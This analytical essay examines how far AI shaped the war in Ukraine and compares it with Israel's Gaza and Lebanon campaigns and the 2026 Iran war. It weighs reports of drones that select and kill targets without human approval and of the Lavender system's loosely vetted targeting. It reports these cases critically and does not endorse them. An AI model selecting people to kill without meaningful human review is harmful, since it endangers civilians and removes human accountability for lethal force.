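Russia was also making progress. In mid-May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that strikes on its own after an operator sets the target. The same month, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described Russian drones flying in groups of two to six, with 30 to 50 launched a day. These drones reportedly selected their own targets and needed no human approval to strike. That would be full autonomy, but the Institute for the Study of War treats them as drones still being tested.

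Ukraine's best-known use of AI in an attack was Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's statement that the software took over when drones lost their signal. According to Dignitas Ukraine's *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?*, its developers had trained it to recognise the bombers' shapes and guide drones to vulnerable places on them. People had chosen the airfields and the kind of aircraft long before, so the software's role was closer to guiding drones on their final approach than to finding targets freely. This was an important use of AI, but a single planned raid is weak evidence about the thousands of attacks that FPV pilots make at the front.

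### The reported killings near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) made public a test that reportedly took place two years earlier. Its source, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, said the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) identifies the source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

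In this account, ten drones entered a "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. People had chosen the area but not the individual victims. If the attack happened as described, it meets the definition of full autonomy. It would have happened in the same year that the Lancet's target lock was failing.

The public evidence for the killings is one man's account, although New Scientist's headline states them as fact. Kokhanovskyy is in a position to know, but he develops drones and could benefit from a reputation for being first. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which would make such an attack hard to check even for an investigator with access. The March 2025 CSIS study, which drew on interviews with Ukrainian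 officials, found no full autonomy on the battlefield. The officials may not have known of the test, mentioned it, or regarded a trial as deployment. The New Scientist report is credible enough to take seriously, but it does not establish that these were the first such killings or that Ukraine repeated the test.

It is also unclear what Ukrainian rules allow. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that prohibition would seem to rule out final guidance, which Ukrainian units use openly, so it presumably applies to the decision to attack and not to the steering.

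The rule that a person approves each strike doesn't seem to be a law either. Bondar, quoted in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, said there was only a white paper from the digital ministry, which aims both to avoid limiting military AI and to comply with international law. International law still binds Ukraine, but the rule rests mostly on policy and on the distrust of the software that Bondar had found among commanders.

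### Kyiv, December 2026

In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reported for NPR on 29 October that both sides were using AI drones and that AI was making drones faster and more capable. Zelensky had warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, which implies that he thought it was not yet doing so.

The clearest sign of change since then comes from long-range Russian drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city as a testing range to improve the software.

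Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says that Russia increasingly uses AI target detection against Kyiv to get round jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, Zelensky's adviser on military technology, explained that a jammed drone normally keeps searching until it runs out of fuel, while a different program makes it strike wherever it is. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, also reports Beskrestnov's view that jamming can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. Beskrestnov is more believable on this point because he was admitting a weakness in Ukraine's own defences.

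His explanation does not make clear how autonomous the drones are. Ukrainian has no articles, so Skuratov's summary could mean that the drone searches for "the target", which its operators chose in advance, or for "a target", meaning anything that fits. Only the second would be full autonomy. If a drone's guidance fails and it dives at whatever is below it, it has not meaningfully selected a target.

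The locations of the strikes also do not show whether people chose the buildings that were hit. On 2 December a jet-powered drone damaged a car park beside the National Opera and the German embassy opposite. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, thinks the growing number of strikes on central Kyiv reflects a change in Russian tactics and a greater willingness to take risks. That suggests that people are deliberately targeting the city centre. But if Beskrestnov's description applies, some of the damage could come from jammed drones hitting buildings that nobody had picked.

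Even without AI, a drone can hit its target accurately. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range Russian drones that carry cameras and relay radio signals to one another in a mesh network. This can let a distant operator see Kyiv live and steer a drone towards a chosen building, much as an FPV pilot does at the front.

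## Whether AI changed the war, and whether Ukraine came first

Whether AI changed the war depends on what would have happened without it. Even a complete count of AI weapons would not settle this, because a drone with a human pilot can do the same damage as one that steers itself. Nobody can rerun the war without AI, so both sides of the argument rely on indirect evidence.

### The case that little changed

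The best-known sceptical remark comes from the Pentagon's Bill LaPlante, who said in November 2022 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine." Bergengruen, writing in February 2024, dated it only to "November" and mentioned it alongside Ukraine's stalled counteroffensive, so it could be read as a comment from November 2023. But Breaking Defense, which covered the speech, refers to events of 1 and 2 November 2022 and to Ukraine's "recent military successes".

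The date matters because LaPlante was explaining Ukraine's advances, not why AI had failed to break a stalemate. He credited the advances to "hardcore production of really serious weaponry". He wanted Congress to spend billions on production lines for munitions, and one defence analyst suspected that he was preparing for a budget fight. He also said that the Pentagon should keep investing in AI. His remark is useful evidence about 2022, when Delta had no AI and Ukraine had yet to buy AI-enhanced drones in large numbers, but it is weak evidence about 2026.

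Stephen Biddle, a Columbia University professor who studies why armies win and lose, concluded in Military Times (2023) that the effect of new military technology in Ukraine was closer to evolution than revolution. He was writing about new technology in general, not AI specifically.

Biddle disputed the widespread view that tank losses in Ukraine proved drones and guided missiles had made the tank obsolete. He noted that Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, whereas Germany lost 113 percent of its starting stock in 1943 alone, when few people thought the tank was obsolete.

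Biddle also estimated how deadly Ukraine's artillery was now that drones were finding its targets. Assuming that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, and using Ukraine's own estimate of the total, he calculated about eight casualties per hundred rounds fired. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw a steady rise of around 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year.

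Three wars are weak evidence of a trend, however. On Biddle's figures, the rate rose by about 0.04 a year from the First World War to the Second, and by about 0.06 a year from then to the war in Ukraine. He gives no figure for any war between those last two, so the later increase could have been gradual, or much of it could have come with the drones. Ukraine's casualty estimate may also be too high, but correcting it would lower the rate and help Biddle's case.

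He says this is because armies adapt. Russia learned to jam the satellite signals that guide HIMARS rockets, and both armies spread out, took cover and hid. The same habits limit AI, since software that recognises tanks is of little use once crews have hidden them.

Biddle's artillery figures are now out of date. Drones were causing 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the front-line kill zone by June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. His broader point holds up better. In autumn 2026 Ukraine retook ground north of Sloviansk in Operation Vivaldi, and soldiers who took part credited a new tactic that they would not describe. Meduza examined the published videos in *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) and found the usual methods. Ukrainian forces wore down the defenders for months, then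 small groups slipped through and advanced 10 to 15 kilometres.

The long stalemate is weaker evidence against AI's importance than it looks. If AI helps both armies, its effects could partly cancel out, and if it helps the weaker army hold on, the front line may barely move. Biddle gives good reason to think that new technology has not brought back fast, deep advances, but that doesn't mean either army could do without it.

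### What supporters say in reply

The testing-ground argument that Ukrainian officials and technology companies made to Bergengruen is about later wars, and by making it they largely concede the sceptics' point about this one.

Another reply is that machines save lives. Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, argued this in July 2026, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. The best evidence comes from ground robots, which carry ammunition and food to forward positions and bring back the wounded. They completed 16,676 such missions in June, more than twice as many as in January, according to ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics*. Soldiers would otherwise have to make these trips within range of Russian drones, so the robots very probably save lives.

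Remote control seems to deserve most of the credit, though. Small Wars Journal notes that ground robots are harder to control than aircraft because operators need a detailed understanding of the terrain. In 2026, Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, and The Decoder is similarly cautious about that case. Fedorov himself described AI drones that attack independently as the next stage.

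### How much of the 2026 recovery came from AI

Ukraine's improved position gives supporters a better argument. Russia gained ground throughout 2025, but Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 and made further gains that spring, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The trend still favoured Ukraine late in the year, but less clearly. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) records Russia's sixth consecutive net loss of territory in the week to 30 November, though the smallest of the six.

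Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) gives AI the most credit, calling Ukraine's "fierce focus on AI and robotics" the core reason for the shift. But the article groups AI with robotics, even though it says that some of the robots are fully under human control and that strike drones did more than anything else to offset Russia's advantage in manpower. Its only figure for the effect of AI comes from a manufacturer, The Fourth Law, which says its TFL-1 guidance module makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target.

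Other analysts give AI a smaller part or explain the recovery without it:

- The Council on Foreign Relations credits "the scaling up of drone operations" in large part, along with longer range. It treats AI as one way to keep a drone flying through jamming, and as one of the technologies that made drones cheaper.
- Kofman, Massicot and Evans (2026), in *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, credit the growing use of drones at all ranges.
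- Jack Watling, in RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, published by a London defence think tank in November 2026, points to Russian weakness. Russia was suffering more than 35,000 casualties a month and losing soldiers faster than it recruited them, and the quality of its forces was falling.
- Bielieskov (2026), in *Ukraine has changed the math of the war*, gives Europe a key role, because it increased its aid when the United States withdrew direct support.

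Drones with AI must have caused some of the Russian casualties that Watling counts, so these explanations overlap. But AI is not the main cause in any of the four.

The strongest case that AI changed the war is Ukraine's mid-range strike campaign against trucks, depots and air defences up to about 200 kilometres behind the front. Much of the campaign relies on the Hornet, a $5,000 drone from a company owned by Eric Schmidt. *Middle-strike operations*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that the Hornet and similar drones can scan the ground and identify targets themselves in the last few kilometres. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, found that Russian jamming had not kept pace with Ukraine's drones and named AI-assisted guidance as one reason (RSIS, 2026). It is still unclear what the software does in an attack. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated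 by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the manufacturer would not comment on how the drone pilots itself.

The Hornet also benefited from technology unrelated to AI. Ukraine's Azov unit fitted it with a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Rob Lee told The Kyiv Independent that this was Azov's own idea. The publication's article, *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics*, says the terminal significantly improved the drone's range and resistance to jamming. Russia had lost its own access to Starlink in February, which may account for some of Ukraine's rapid gains that month.

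Something close to an experiment took place in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). A Ukrainian official said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of a new cap (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*), while SpaceX denied that anything had changed. Military sources said the limits were hampering the mid-range campaign (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

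If onboard AI could replace the pilot on these flights, a worse connection should have done much less harm. This is a rough test, since Ukraine wanted the cap lifted and had reason to stress the damage. Starshield also guides interceptors, which need to fly fast to catch Russia's jet-powered drones. Even so, the damage suggests that many of Ukraine's most useful drones still depended on a remote human operator in late 2026.

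The campaign's effect is also uncertain. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 55 strikes on supply vehicles in April and 130 in May, and occupied cities ran short of fuel. But *AI drones* (Events in Ukraine, 2026) cites an estimate by Clément Molin, an analyst sympathetic to Ukraine, that the strikes hit at most 1 to 5 percent of vehicles on the key roads. Lee expected some effect on Russian offensives but thought the overall impact was still unclear.

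To measure how much AI contributed, Ukraine would need to fly the same model of drone at similar targets, in the same weeks and against the same jamming, with the software on for some flights and off for others, and count both hits and failures. Without such a trial, strike totals are hard to interpret. Zelensky said that mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and April 2026. If he meant hits, Ukraine could have achieved that by flying four times as many drones, or the same number with a module as good as The Fourth Law says TFL-1 is. Measuring AI's effect on the war would also require estimating how much the extra hits reduced Russian supplies and accounting for what Russia's own AI did to Ukraine. No such study appears to be public.

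### Israel's two first AI wars

Israel's claim to the first AI war predates the Russian invasion by about nine months. It concerns Operation Guardian of the Walls, in which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) fought Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza for 11 days in May 2021. Ahronheim's *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*, in the Jerusalem Post, appears to be the original report. The EurAsian Times repeated its main quotation before the end of May, so the claim dates from that month.

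The officer quoted was more cautious than the headline. He said, "For the first time, artificial intelligence was a key component and power multiplier," and called the campaign the first of its kind "for the IDF", which limits the claim to one army. The broader claim comes from the headline, as *Time*'s came from its cover, although Ahronheim attributes the phrase to the military.

The AI was used for decision support. An officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, later told a conference that his team had analysed people's connections and ranked them to find members of Hamas. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" during the fighting, and that finding that many had sometimes taken almost a year. Two hundred targets in 11 days is a small total compared with what came later, but it shows that an army was using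 AI for targeting in combat before Ukraine did.

Israel used much more AI after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Fortune (2024) summarises an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call into Lavender, an AI system that identified people for assassination. Their intelligence sources said the programme was far more indiscriminate than in the past, when the army had to establish carefully that someone was a senior Hamas operative before killing him.

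*How the IDF Rewired the Battlefield for the First AI War* (Ahronheim, September 2025), by the same reporter who had covered the 2021 claim, quotes a former senior officer who called the wars Israel was then fighting the first AI war. The article notes that the IDF had already said the same of its fighting in 2021.

The officer told The Jerusalem Post that AI drove 80 percent of Israeli strikes during the 2024 ground war in Lebanon, and that senior officers checked every target. His figure is uncertain because he helped build the system and because "AI-driven" is about as vague as Karp's "responsible for most of the targeting". Still, if it is even roughly right, Israel relied more heavily on AI for targeting in 2024 than Ukraine did.

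### Iran, and Palantir's new first

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, which had sent Ukraine 267 points of interest on its busiest day, helped strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

The Iran figure shows that Maven supported a very large air campaign, but not how many of the targets Maven found. Planners can list fixed targets long before a war starts, and the number a military hits in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has. Ukraine's own figures for 2025 average about 2,100 destroyed or damaged targets a day, though many of those were single vehicles or soldiers.

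AI also had some newer uses in Iran. An opinion column, *The First AI War* (2026), cites The Economist's report that the United States is thought to have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, to process intelligence, select targets and run simulations. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* reports that Israel used AI to predict where Iranian missiles would land, which gave civilians earlier and more precise warnings.

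| War | What AI did | Reported scale | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, May 2021 | Ranked people as possible targets | 200 new targets in 11 days | Officers, by Israel's account |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Recognised equipment and soldiers in video; steered some drones | About 12,000 detections a week by Avengers in 2024 | People, with a few reported exceptions |
| Gaza and Lebanon, from 2023 | Identified people and other targets | 80 percent of strikes in Lebanon, according to a former officer | Officers, by Israel's account; +972's sources describe much looser vetting |
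| Iran, 2026 | Supported targeting; predicted missile impacts | More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours with Maven's help | People, according to Anthropic's chief executive |

In March 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg TV that people would look back on Iran as "the first large-scale combat operation that was really driven" by AI. Like Karp, Sankar was praising his own company's product. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reproduces the interview's main points.

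The two executives' claims are hard to reconcile. If Palantir's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, AI was already driving a large war by 2023, and Iran was not the first. Sankar could answer that the software had improved greatly, or that the Americans used it more thoroughly than the Ukrainians. Either answer would mean AI played a smaller part in Ukraine than Karp had suggested.

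None of these wars was the first in which an army used AI, since Maven was already searching drone video in 2017. People who use the label therefore need a stricter definition, and they tend to choose one that makes the newest system, often their own, the first to qualify. Israel has the better claim to have been first with targeting software. Ukraine's case is stronger for AI on the weapons themselves, because both armies there have used drones that steer themselves to a target, whereas the claims for Gaza and Iran rest mainly on software that helps people choose what to strike.
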